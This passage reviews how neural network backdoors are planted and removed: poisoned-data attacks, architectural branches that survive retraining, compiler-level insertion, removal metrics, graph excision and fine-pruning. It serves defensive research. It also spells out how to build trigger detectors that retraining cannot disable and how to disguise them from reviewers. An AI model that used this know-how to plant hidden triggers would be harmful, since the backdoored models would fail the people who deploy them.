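# Removing neural network backdoors by sub-graph excision, unlearning and signed toolchains, and how far each works

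## Backdoors, where they are planted and how their removal is measured

A backdoor in a neural network, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and activates with a trigger, a secret input pattern the attacker chooses. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. The three main remedies are to cut the malicious part out of the network, to retrain the network until it stops responding to the trigger, and to sign the model and the tools that build it so that later tampering can be detected.

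Each remedy acts on a different part of the system. A neural network has an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture determines which operations the network performs and how data flows between them. The network's computation graph is a diagram of these connected operations. The weights are the numbers inside the operations, often millions of them, and training adjusts them until the network gives good answers.

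### An example: the stop sign and the sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends its design to an outside trainer, who returns the finished weights. The user tests the returned model on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A malicious trainer therefore needs a model that scores well on clean images and misbehaves on images that carry the trigger.

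Their first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They added triggered copies of randomly chosen training images, gave each copy the attacker's chosen wrong label, and trained the network on the mixture. In one version, the attacker wanted each triggered digit read as the next one up, and this worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly better than the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor, so it would have passed a user's acceptance test.

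Gu and colleagues then backdoored a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

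An attacker may also want the network to be wrong without caring which wrong answer it gives. In an untargeted version of the sign attack, Gu and colleagues trained the network to misclassify signs with the yellow square, and its accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3%. The network without the backdoor scored 82.0% on images with the same square, so the square itself caused very little of the drop.

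Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored US detector to Swedish signs, as a user might, by retraining its last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. This weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a US network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way.

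### Where an attacker can plant one

Gu and colleagues noted that the simplest backdoor would be a second, small network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one. They ruled it out because in their scenario the user specifies the architecture and would notice an extra network. Later attackers dropped that restriction. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) from the Alan Turing Institute, identifies five places along a model's route to deployment where malicious logic can enter, each of which calls for a different inspection.

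To find a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, as in the digit and sign experiments, the defender would have to examine the training examples and their labels, which a buyer of a finished model usually does not have. Even a developer who has them may not be able to check them all. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, consider full validation all but impossible at the scale modern systems need. Looking only for wrong labels would also miss some backdoors, since the TrojAI evaluators built backdoored malware detectors by inserting triggers into harmless files and leaving the labels correct.

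An attacker can also change the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that alters selected weights of a language model using only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often reaches attack success near 100%. Because there is no malicious code to find, the defender has to study the finished weights, either by looking for statistical oddities in them or by searching for inputs that trigger strange behaviour.

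Third, an attacker who controls the architecture can plant an architectural backdoor, a branch in the computation graph that stays inactive until the trigger appears. Retraining the weights does not remove the branch. The defender needs the graph and a trustworthy record of the intended design to compare it with.

A model with a clean design can still acquire a backdoor later, because models rarely run in the form their developers wrote. An export tool or compiler first translates the model into an intermediate representation, a lower-level form that software can optimise for a particular device. Childress and colleagues review attacks in which a compromised tool inserts a malicious branch during that translation. The branch doesn't appear in the source code, so the defender has to inspect the translated file, and preferably the final machine code too, and compare each with the version that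 passed the audit.

Finally, many models run on specialised chips, and Childress and colleagues discuss the risk that a chip contains malicious circuitry. To rule that out, a defender would have to examine the circuit design or, for reconfigurable chips, the file that configures them. Vendors often keep both proprietary, and inspecting the model's files is no substitute for examining them.

A defender who finds no backdoor at one of these points still knows little about the points after it. An attacker can also use several points at once, for example by poisoning the dataset and tampering with the compiler, so that repairing one leaves the other working.

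### How researchers measure removal

Most experiments on backdoor removal measure clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A good defence lowers the ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

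Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, calls it robust accuracy. For a targeted backdoor, the ASR and triggered accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to other wrong classes. An untargeted backdoor has no target class, so triggered accuracy is used to measure the attack's success, and a low value means that the attack works.

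The simplest triggered accuracy ratio divides a model's triggered accuracy by its own clean accuracy, so 1 means the trigger makes no difference to accuracy. The ratio is 1.3 / 86.4, or about 0.02, for the untargeted sign attack and 82.0 / 90.0, or about 0.91, for the honest network. BackdoorBench does not include this ratio among its metrics. A researcher could reasonably choose another denominator, such as an honest model's accuracy on the same triggered images, so a quoted ratio is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

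A low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 triggered images, none of which truly belongs to the attacker's target class, through a ten-class model before and after two defences.

| | Backdoored model | After defence A | After defence B | Defence B, then brief retuning by an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as the attacker's target | 960 | 30 | 30 | 850 |
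| Classified correctly | 30 | 450 | 890 | 130 |
| Classified as another wrong class | 10 | 520 | 80 | 20 |
| Attack success rate | 96% | 3% | 3% | 85% |
| Triggered accuracy | 3% | 45% | 89% | 13% |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Triggered accuracy ratio | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The two defences have the same ASR and clean accuracy, but after defence A the trigger still makes the model misclassify more than half of the images it is added to. The attacker can no longer choose which mistake the model makes, but can still use the trigger to cause one.

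Wu and colleagues plotted attack success rate (ASR) against triggered accuracy for many pairs of attack and defence. They found that the amount by which the sum of the two fell short of 100% grew with the number of classes in the dataset. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. They attribute this to the correct label being harder to recover when there are more wrong labels.

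Defence B looks successful on every measure in its column, but the last column shows what those measures can miss. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took models that published defences had brought to a low ASR and trained them for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The ASR rose again, to an average of about 82% for one pruning method and 85% for one retraining method. Models that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR under the same treatment, which suggests that the defences had left traces of the backdoor that an attacker could revive.

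A tester needs a known trigger to compute the ASR, and researchers have one because they planted it. If the model has a second trigger that nobody has found, all of these figures can look excellent while that trigger still works. A company that has just downloaded a suspicious model may not know any trigger, in which case it cannot compute the ASR.

Benchmark designers have folded the basic measures into single scores, with mixed results. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate is

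DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2,

with the drops written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. TrojAI's score, called Fidelity, multiplies the proportional reduction in ASR by the proportion of clean accuracy that survives, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0. In the invented example both defences get a DER of about 0.96 and a Fidelity of about 0.95, because neither formula contains triggered accuracy. Wu and colleagues added a robust improvement rate, which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in triggered accuracy. It does separate the two, at 0.70 for A and 0.92 for B. It would not have predicted the last column.

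### The remedies and a recipe that combines them

When the backdoor is a separate branch, a defender can excise it by deleting that sub-graph (a connected group of operations) and reconnecting what remains. Pruning is the nearest equivalent for a backdoor in learned weights, and it sets chosen neurons, channels or weights to zero. Unlearning keeps the whole network and trains it further, typically on triggered inputs with their correct labels, to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's output. Researchers often use "purification" as a general term for pruning or retraining a finished model to remove a backdoor.

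A cryptographic signature on a set of model files lets the recipient check who signed them and whether they have changed since, but it does not remove a backdoor. Signing is useful after a repair, or without one if the model was clean to begin with.

In their July 2025 survey, Childress and colleagues combine these ideas into a recipe for architectural backdoors, in which the defender detects all suspect paths, prunes or redirects them, and re-exports the model under a trusted, signed compiler. For detection, they suggest comparing the graph with the intended design or probing the model with unusual inputs. The defender should test again after each cut. If the ASR is still partly elevated, for example at around 40%, they take that as a sign of further hidden branches, which the defender then removes too. The compiler must be trusted because a compromised one could quietly restore what the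 defender has removed.

Childress and colleagues report no end-to-end test of this recipe, though its logic is sensible. They cite separate studies for separate steps, and don't describe a backdoored model that was successfully cleaned using all three. The measurement problem also remains, because a defender can retest the ASR only with a known trigger, and each hidden branch may respond to a different one. Childress and colleagues also warn that cutting works poorly when an attacker has built the malicious logic into operations that the model needs for its normal work.

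### What the benchmarks cover

BackdoorBench, the broadest shared benchmark for image classifiers, would be the natural place to test such a recipe. In their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning levels, from 0.1% to 10% of the training data. Most defences lowered the ASR without much loss of clean accuracy, but their scores fell sharply on Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset.

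All 20 attacks work through the training data, control of the training process, or both. Childress and colleagues say BackdoorBench includes a few tests of malicious gating operations, which would be a modest start on architectural backdoors, but Wu and colleagues' list contains no such attack and no attack on a compiler.

TrojAI, which began work in 2020, is much larger. Research teams submitted their software for evaluation to the US standards agency NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them with backdoors, ranging from image classifiers and malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Nearly all of these models were for testing detection. Only two datasets, one of image classifiers and one of language models, were for removal. Together they contain 334 models, 45 of which were in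 the withheld test sets.

Childress and colleagues contradict themselves on whether TrojAI ever tested architectural backdoors. In two passages, they say that its Round 15, which they date to 2024, turned to structural backdoors, with model files that contained hidden branches. But in their comparison tables, they describe TrojAI's structural coverage as minimal and list no compiler-level attacks.

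The programme's own account supports the tables. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI hid its backdoors in the values of the weights and set architectural ones aside because a buyer can compare a network's definition with well-known published designs and ask the seller to justify any difference. They call this check "relatively straightforward".

The dates do not fit the claim about Round 15 either. Reese and colleagues list the datasets by month, without round numbers, but NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* labels the question-answering set of September 2021 as Round 8, and that set is also eighth by date. Counting forward from there puts Round 15 in August 2023, though this is an inference because NIST's label for that round is missing from these records. Of the two datasets with that date, one consists of question-answering models that NIST describes as poisoned with a known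 trigger, and the other consists of agents trained to navigate a simple grid world. Neither matches the description of hidden branches in model files.

TrojAI's reason for leaving out architectural backdoors holds best when a buyer receives a readable network definition in a familiar style. It does not apply to a branch that a compiler adds after the buyer has checked the definition, and neither TrojAI nor BackdoorBench includes such a case. Researchers studying excision or compiler attacks have therefore mostly had to build their own test models, usually only a few, and their results are hard to compare across groups.

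## Removing a malicious branch from the computation graph

Most of the hard evidence on architectural backdoors comes from two papers with four authors in common. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) named these backdoors and showed that one could survive complete retraining. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build one for any trigger, using a formula that no choice of weights can disable. Both papers are mainly about attacks. Measurements of excision are scarce, so the case for it rests mostly on the mathematics of these designs.

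In both papers the attacker controls only the model definition, the file that lists a network's operations and how they connect. The user downloads the definition, trains the network on their own data, checks its accuracy and deploys it. Langford and colleagues give the example of a private road whose operator uses a downloaded model to read licence plates. A driver who wants to avoid being recorded has planted a branch in the model that makes it report a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate. The sticker still works after the operator retrains the model on local photographs.

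### Why retraining leaves the branch in place

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain their design using AlexNet, an image classifier with three main stages. Convolutional layers extract features from the image, a pooling layer shrinks them to a fixed size, and fully connected layers choose the class. The attacker replaces the pooling layer with a version that has a second input, which comes directly from the original image. A small detector on this connection checks for a 3×3 checkerboard of black and white pixels. It adds almost nothing to the pooled features unless the checkerboard is present, in which case it adds a very large number that overwhelms the layers that choose the class.

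With pixel values x running from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the detector computes

A = avgpool((e^(βx) − δ)^α) × avgpool((e^(−βx) − δ)^α),

where avgpool averages over a 3×3 region and α, β and δ are constants. The first factor is large where the region contains white pixels and the second where it contains black ones, so the product is large only where both occur together. Bober-Irizar and colleagues give settings for an earlier version that looked for a plain white square: β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10. With those settings a white pixel contributes about 224 to the first factor, a mid-grey pixel 0 and a black pixel 0.01. A checkerboard of five white and four black pixels would then score about 12,400, and a solid white patch about 2. The earlier version lacked the second factor, and ordinary white areas in photographs could set it off.

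The constants in this formula are part of the detector's definition, so training does not change them, and a user who discards every weight and retrains from scratch gets the same detector. Because the formula is fixed, the detector has to read the raw image. After a few convolutional layers, the features depend on weights that the attacker cannot predict, and a fixed formula could no longer recognise the checkerboard in them.

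Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with two that are stored in the weights. One is Gu and colleagues' poisoned-data attack, and the other is a "handcrafted" attack that edits a trained network's weights directly. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and each row shows the best of 50 trained models. The last two columns are from separate experiments on other images.

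| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | After fine-tuning on new traffic signs | After retraining from scratch on faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded gradually | Gone |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass | Gone |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% | Still working | Still working |

A triggered accuracy of 10% is equivalent to random guessing among ten classes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also report a "triggered accuracy ratio" (clean accuracy divided by triggered accuracy) of 8.02 for their backdoor. The inverse ratio, used in the earlier traffic sign example, is 0.12.

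In the retraining experiment, the attacker trained the networks on CIFAR-10, and the defender then wiped all the weights and trained the networks on a different task, recognising the faces of 12 celebrities. After that, the checkerboard trigger had no more effect on the two networks with weight-based backdoors than on an honest network. In the network with the architectural backdoor, it cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of chance. In the examples Bober-Irizar and colleagues show, this network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith with 100% confidence. Clean accuracy fell modestly. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

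This attack is untargeted, since the attacker cannot predict which class the swamped layers will output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a targeted variant by adding the detector's signal to a single output of the final layer. After retraining from scratch, the model assigned 100% of triggered images to whichever class they had chosen. They preferred the untargeted version because an unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

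Retraining does defeat some architectural backdoors. If a detector often fires on ordinary training images, the surrounding weights can learn a matching function and subtract it. Detectors that read intermediate features instead of the image failed consistently. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used a search algorithm to look for network designs that were naturally sensitive to a trigger. The designs it found were only slightly sensitive, and ordinary training removed even that within a few passes. Their checkerboard branch survives because it almost never fires during training, but they observed this on particular datasets, and it is not guaranteed to hold on others.

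Langford and colleagues supplied the guarantee. Call the honest network f and let d be a fixed detector whose output equals some value v whenever the trigger is present. They sharpen it into

d*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α × (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α,

where ReLU is a standard operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. On the trigger both ReLU terms are 0, so d* is 1. If d misses v by 0.3 and α is 20, d* is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. (The miss has to stay below 2, because beyond that the power grows instead of shrinking, so the attacker must keep the detector's output within a narrow range.) The backdoored network is then

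f*(x) = f(x)(1 − d*(x)).

f* equals f when the trigger is absent and outputs zero for every class when it is present, regardless of the weights inside f. Adding a new final layer would not help, since it would receive the same zeros for every triggered image.

A defender who has found the trigger can weaken many learned backdoors by training the network to classify triggered images correctly, but the formula also prevents this. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error would change with that weight. For f*, this rate of change contains the factor 1 − d*(x), which is 0 on every triggered image, so training on those images doesn't change the weights.

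Langford and colleagues detect arbitrary patterns with logic circuits built from ordinary neural-network operations. For two inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, the expression sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)) is 0 only when both are 1. That makes it a NAND gate, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates. A platform could not realistically ban such gates by listing them, because a random search found 1,067 exact ways to make one from four standard operations. Langford and colleagues built twelve kinds of backdoor along these lines and tested them on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a common image classifier. All twelve had an attack success rate of 100%, and none reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

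### Cutting the branch out

The property that makes f* immune to retraining also makes it easy to repair, if the defender can see it. For example, a sign classifier f might score an image 2.1 for "stop", 0.3 for "speed limit" and −1.0 for "yield". f* multiplies all three scores by 1 when the trigger is absent, so the answer is still "stop", and by 0 when the trigger is present, so the three classes tie. In the graph, one route runs from the image through f, and another runs from the image through the detector and a subtraction. The two meet at a multiplication just before the output. The defender deletes the second route and the multiplication, then connects the end of f directly to the output. The remaining graph computes f for every input, including triggered ones.

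The backdoor also leaves the weights inside f unchanged. Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without the backdoor from the same random starting point, with all other randomness switched off, and the final weights were identical bit for bit. This follows from the formula, because if d* is 0 on every training image, f and f* produce the same errors and receive the same corrections at every step. Removing the branch therefore gives the same network that training without the backdoor would have produced, so clean accuracy should not fall.

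Removing the branch is slightly less effective when its detector is leaky, meaning that it gives small signals on ordinary images. The checkerboard detector of Bober-Irizar and colleagues is one example. Langford and colleagues loaded the weights of a clean ResNet18 with 92.96% accuracy into three backdoored designs with leaky detectors. At the leakiest setting, one design dropped to 90.76%, while the other two kept their accuracy. Networks that they trained with leaky detectors also ended up with different weights from clean ones, so cutting out the branch leaves weights that have adjusted to a signal that is no longer there. The damage should be small, and a short round of training on clean data should repair it, but Langford and colleagues did not test this.

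On a real model, the work starts with the graph of the file that will run. Langford and colleagues advise checking this graph after the compiler has made all its optimisations. The optimised graph is harder to read, but a check of the source code misses anything the compiler adds. Some viewing tools draw only the parts of a network that have weights, so they don't show a detector made of fixed operations.

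The defender then compares this graph with a trusted reference for the same design. Childress and colleagues recommend saving such a reference during development, so that software can flag extra layers, unexpected gates and unfamiliar operations. The comparison is easiest when the clean graph is simple. For example, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a backdoor on a camera model that suppressed any "person" result when a red square appeared in the top left corner of the picture. The model's clean graph was a single path from image to answer, so the added logic would be easy to spot in a comparison.

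But many models have no single correct reference. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 in one popular library differs from both the published design and a popular community version. Nobody planted these differences, but a comparison will still flag them, and someone has to judge whether each one is malicious.

The defender can narrow the list because a fixed detector works only on data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, and a typical network has few places where such data is available. One is the raw input, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any design with a direct connection from the input to the output. Later work showed that tracing every path from the raw image helps but is not enough. Langford and colleagues backdoored the image classifier GoogLeNet with a detector that takes the network's own class scores as input instead of the image. The meaning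 of these scores is also fixed, and the detector activates when an image has features of three particular classes at once. They identify a third place to check, the output of any borrowed component whose weights the user keeps frozen. The defender has to trace the data from all three.

Deleting the branch is then a small edit. *ShadowLogic* (2025), a paper about backdoors in the graphs of language models, notes that standard Python libraries let an attacker insert nodes into a finished model in ONNX, a common file format for computation graphs. The defender can use the same libraries to remove nodes. The defender must replace the branch's output with a neutral value, which is 1 where the branch multiplies the main signal, as in f*, and 0 where it adds to the signal, as in the checkerboard design. In the checkerboard design, the defender must also put back an ordinary pooling layer, because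 the later layers expect features of a fixed size.

After removing the branch, the defender compares the model's outputs on ordinary images with those from before the cut. If the detector was exact, the outputs should be numerically identical, which is a much stricter test than comparing accuracy. The test also helps settle doubtful cases, because removing a part that does useful work changes the outputs. If removing a part changes no output on thousands of ordinary images, that part contributed nothing to them. Some harmless code, such as a safety limit that is never reached, can also be removed without changing the outputs, so a match is only grounds for suspicion.

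One advantage of excision over the methods for learned backdoors is that the deleted branch contains a description of the trigger. Unless the attacker has used cryptography to hide the pattern, the defender can often read it from the detector's constants or logic, or run the detector on its own and search for inputs that set it off. The defender can then test the repaired model on the real trigger, but passing this test shows only that the deleted branch is gone. A second branch with a different trigger would not affect the result, so the defender has to repeat both the tracing and the test until no unexplained path remains.

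### Branches that use the network's own operations

The worked example is an easy case. Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by the route the signal takes from the detector to the place where it does damage, which largely determines how hard the malicious branch is to remove.

In a separate-path backdoor, such as f* or the checkerboard design, the signal has its own route, so the defender can delete that whole route without removing anything the network needs.

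A shared-path backdoor lies in the sequence of operations that every image passes through, and it alters the data only when the trigger is present. The graph shows one or more extra operations in that sequence, with no side branch. If those operations leave ordinary data unchanged, the defender can remove them and connect the layers on either side. They are hard to recognise because clean networks also commonly contain layers that rescale or clip their input. If the attacker has built the trigger detector into an operation the network needs, the defender has to replace that operation with a clean equivalent, which requires knowing what the clean version looked like.

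An interleaved backdoor splits its trigger detection between separate parts of the network. One partial detector marks the data, the marked data passes through some of the network's normal layers, and a second detector checks for the mark before it acts. Each piece looks fairly harmless by itself, and Langford and colleagues consider this type potentially very difficult to detect. Because every piece must fire, removing any one of them disables the chain. An attacker can counter this by planting several chains, and Langford and colleagues note that many can exist side by side in one network. A defender who breaks one chain may therefore see no change in the attack.

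Backdoors that are harder to remove take more code to write. In minimal versions, separate-path backdoors took 6 to 9 extra lines and interleaved ones 15 to 22. A shared-path backdoor that forces a chosen class took more than 100 lines, because its signal has to resemble genuine features of that class. One version of it made the network more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice. The other eleven variants added between 3.5% and 8% to the running time, which a user would probably miss without a clean copy for comparison.

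No one has published excision results for any of the twelve variants. Based on the reasoning above, a defender should be able to remove a separate path cleanly, as well as an inline operation once someone has identified it, and is most likely to stop too early when removing interleaved chains.

### Whether people find the branch

Langford and colleagues tested how well 11 people from a university computer science department (five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates) could spot these backdoors in code. In the first part, the participants did not know about the backdoors. They looked at pairs of network definitions for a minute each and chose the one they would rather use. In six of the pairs, one network had a backdoor, and participants chose that network 12 times out of 36. They explained their choices by coding style, simplicity and familiarity. The few who noticed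 the malicious code mostly dismissed it as a part of the network they did not understand.

In the second part, Langford and colleagues explained what architectural backdoors were and gave participants two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious. The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 inspections of backdoored networks, or 37%. (The figure in the paper's text is 10 out of 55, which includes 25 inspections of clean networks. The total in its table is also 10, but the rows add up to 11.) Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 inspections of clean networks. They most often suspected a routine that downloads ready-made weights, followed by one that rescales images using hard-coded numbers.

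Detection rates varied a lot with the disguise. Participants found the backdoor in four of five inspections of one network, but in only one of eight inspections of the GoogLeNet version that reads its own class scores. In another network, the malicious code used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like the Latin "x", so that two different variables appeared to be one. The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but only one of six participants found the backdoor. An exported graph would defeat that trick, because its connections follow the data, not the spelling of variable names.

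Langford and colleagues describe the study as anecdotal, which is fair given that it had only 11 participants. Childress and colleagues cite the same 37% as the share of "professional reviewers" who noticed an injected sub-graph, but the participants were students and the figure counts inspections, not people. The participants had two minutes, the source code and no reference copy. The study is a good reason not to rely on a quick read-through, but it provides little evidence about how a defender would do with an afternoon, a graph viewer and a trusted version to compare against.

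In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored definitions to two chatbots. Google's Bard explicitly identified the backdoor in about half of the cases, while ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, found almost none. Bard also raised false alarms, naming five suspicious components in one clean network and four in another. Both systems are long out of date, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

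*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates model comparison. It recovers a running model's structure and code from computer memory, matches it with a library of known base models and lists the differences. It matched all 21 test models to the right base, including one in which 83.3% had been customised. In one case study, a drone's vision system contained 59,054 functions. The tool traced its model to YOLOv5, a well-known object detector, and reported 20 differences in the code, few enough for a person to read. Oygenblik and colleagues built the tool to make unknown models testable, and these differences were legitimate customisations. A planted branch would also appear on such a list, but the reader would still have to recognise it as malicious.

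That last step is difficult because clean networks can contain structures that resemble backdoors. Langford and colleagues say that part of YOLOv5's own graph "looks a lot like a backdoor". Childress and colleagues describe a commercial scanner that flagged a public model file called SoccerTwos as containing an architectural backdoor, although no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger it. A defender who deletes every suspicious path will damage some clean models.

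### Wrapping the model instead of cutting it

Langford and colleagues propose a weight sandbox for a defender who suspects a malicious branch but cannot find it. The defender adds one small trainable layer before the model and another after it, so that the trigger is too distorted to match when it reaches the detector.

They report testing the sandbox on their own backdoors, but they give no numbers, and the accompanying figure is a code listing. They write in one passage that the sandbox "effectively disrupts" the backdoors while preserving accuracy, but in another that it partially disables the backdoor and causes a minor loss of performance. Without attack success rates from before and after sandboxing, readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

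The sandbox is probably only partly effective. The front layer in their listing is a 1×1 convolution, which can only remix the colours of each pixel separately. Ordinary training does not specifically favour a remix that ruins the trigger, because the trigger does not occur in the training data. An attacker who obtained the layer's few weights could also work backwards to design a new trigger that the layer turns into the old one. Langford and colleagues acknowledge that the malicious behaviour is still inside the model and that only the way to invoke it has become unknown. The sandbox is therefore a stopgap for someone who cannot excise the branch.

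### Figures for excision and retraining that lack a source

Childress and colleagues say that Bober-Irizar and colleagues reduced attack success from 100% to 2%, with no loss of clean accuracy, by excising the checkerboard branch. Neither the 2023 conference paper by Bober-Irizar and colleagues nor its supplement contains such an experiment. Their 2022 preprint reports the same CIFAR-10 accuracies and tests direct use, fine-tuning and retraining, none of which removes the branch.

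A fall in attack success from 100% to about 2% doesn't fit the design either. The main checkerboard attack is untargeted, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues measure it by triggered accuracy, so only the targeted variant has a 100% success rate to start from. Cutting out a separate branch that forces one class would probably leave a rate of about 2%, since a repaired classifier still puts a few images in that class by mistake. The figure is therefore plausible as a prediction, but it should not appear in a list of measured results.

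Childress and colleagues also write that the backdoor of Langford and colleagues kept a 96.2% attack success rate after clean retraining on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, while a poisoned-data backdoor fell below 2%. The 2024 preprint reports 100% on CIFAR-10, but neither its main text nor its appendix includes ImageNet retraining or the 96.2% figure. The survey cites the version that Langford and colleagues (2025) published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so the number may come from an experiment added there, and that version is the first place to check before using it. The result would be slightly odd, because a branch that overrides the output regardless of the weights should not lose 3.8 percentage points to retraining. Even without this number, the face-recognition experiment and the formula for f* both support the broader claim that these backdoors survive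 retraining.

The advice that a remaining success rate of around 40% points to further hidden branches is a rule of thumb, and Childress and colleagues offer no data for it. It also fits exact backdoors poorly. If two branches respond to the same trigger and force the same answer, removing one leaves the success rate at 100%. If the second branch has its own trigger, removing the first brings the measured rate down to almost nothing, and the model looks clean even though the second branch is still there. An intermediate figure such as 40% would more naturally come from an incomplete cut, or from an imprecise detector that fires on only some triggered images, and the defender would still have work to do.

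More recent work has not yet filled the gap. Akella's *Forensic Detection and Mitigation of Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes a tool called CherryPAI that rebuilds a model's graph from compiled code, looks for paths that depart from the expected design, and enables their removal without the source code. The description gives no measurements and lists the full paper as forthcoming. The missing experiment would be easy to run, since Langford and colleagues provide sample code for all twelve of their variants. A research group could build models from that code, mix them with clean ones, and give them to people who had not seen the code. It could then record which branches they cut, how well the attack still worked, and how many clean models they broke.

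## Pruning the neurons and paths that carry a learned backdoor

A backdoor learned from poisoned data changes only a network's weights and leaves its computation graph the same as a clean network's, so there is no extra branch to find or delete. The defender has to work out which neurons or connections carry the backdoor and switch them off without breaking the rest of the network.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up along with a constant (the bias), and usually applies ReLU, which turns negative results into 0. The result is its activation, which it passes on. In an image classifier, each channel applies one pattern detector across the whole picture and counts as a single neuron.

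### Neurons that stay quiet on clean data

Gu and colleagues noticed that images containing the trigger activate some neurons that clean images barely activate. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this observation in *Fine-Pruning*. The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount (4 percentage points in their tests).

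Pruning passes through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and the ASR falls sharply. After that, the defender starts removing neurons that the normal task needs, and clean accuracy falls. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy and can't tell when the second phase ends, so under the stopping rule pruning continues until the third has begun. In the tests, the ASR dropped only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

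Pruning alone did not always remove the backdoor, and neither did fine-tuning, a short round of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning can leave the backdoor neurons unchanged because a neuron that is inactive on clean data does not affect the error there. Fine-pruning combines the two methods, first removing the neurons with little activity on clean data and then fine-tuning the rest. Liu and colleagues tested it on a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic sign detector triggered by a Post-it note.

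| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR, no defence | 100% | 77% | 99% |
| ASR, pruning only | 0% | 13% | 35% |
| ASR, fine-tuning only | 0% | 44% | 92% |
| ASR, fine-pruning | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 97.8% | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Clean accuracy, fine-pruning | 97.8% | 98.8% | 87.3% |

The 29% for traffic signs looks worse than it is, because even a network without a backdoor would score above zero. The attack is untargeted, and Liu and colleagues define its success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones. Gu and colleagues' detector without a backdoor had a ratio of about 0.91, which would count as a success rate of about 9%.

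Liu and colleagues also built an attack against their own pruning step. The attacker trains the backdoor into the small set of neurons that the normal task uses and leaves the idle ones as decoys, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only decoys. On the face recogniser, the ASR did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. On spoken digits, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points for the ordinary backdoor. Fine-pruning still reduced the ASR to 0% on both, because the shared neurons are active on clean data and retraining changes them. On traffic signs, the ASR after fine-pruning was 37%.

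### When one neuron does both jobs

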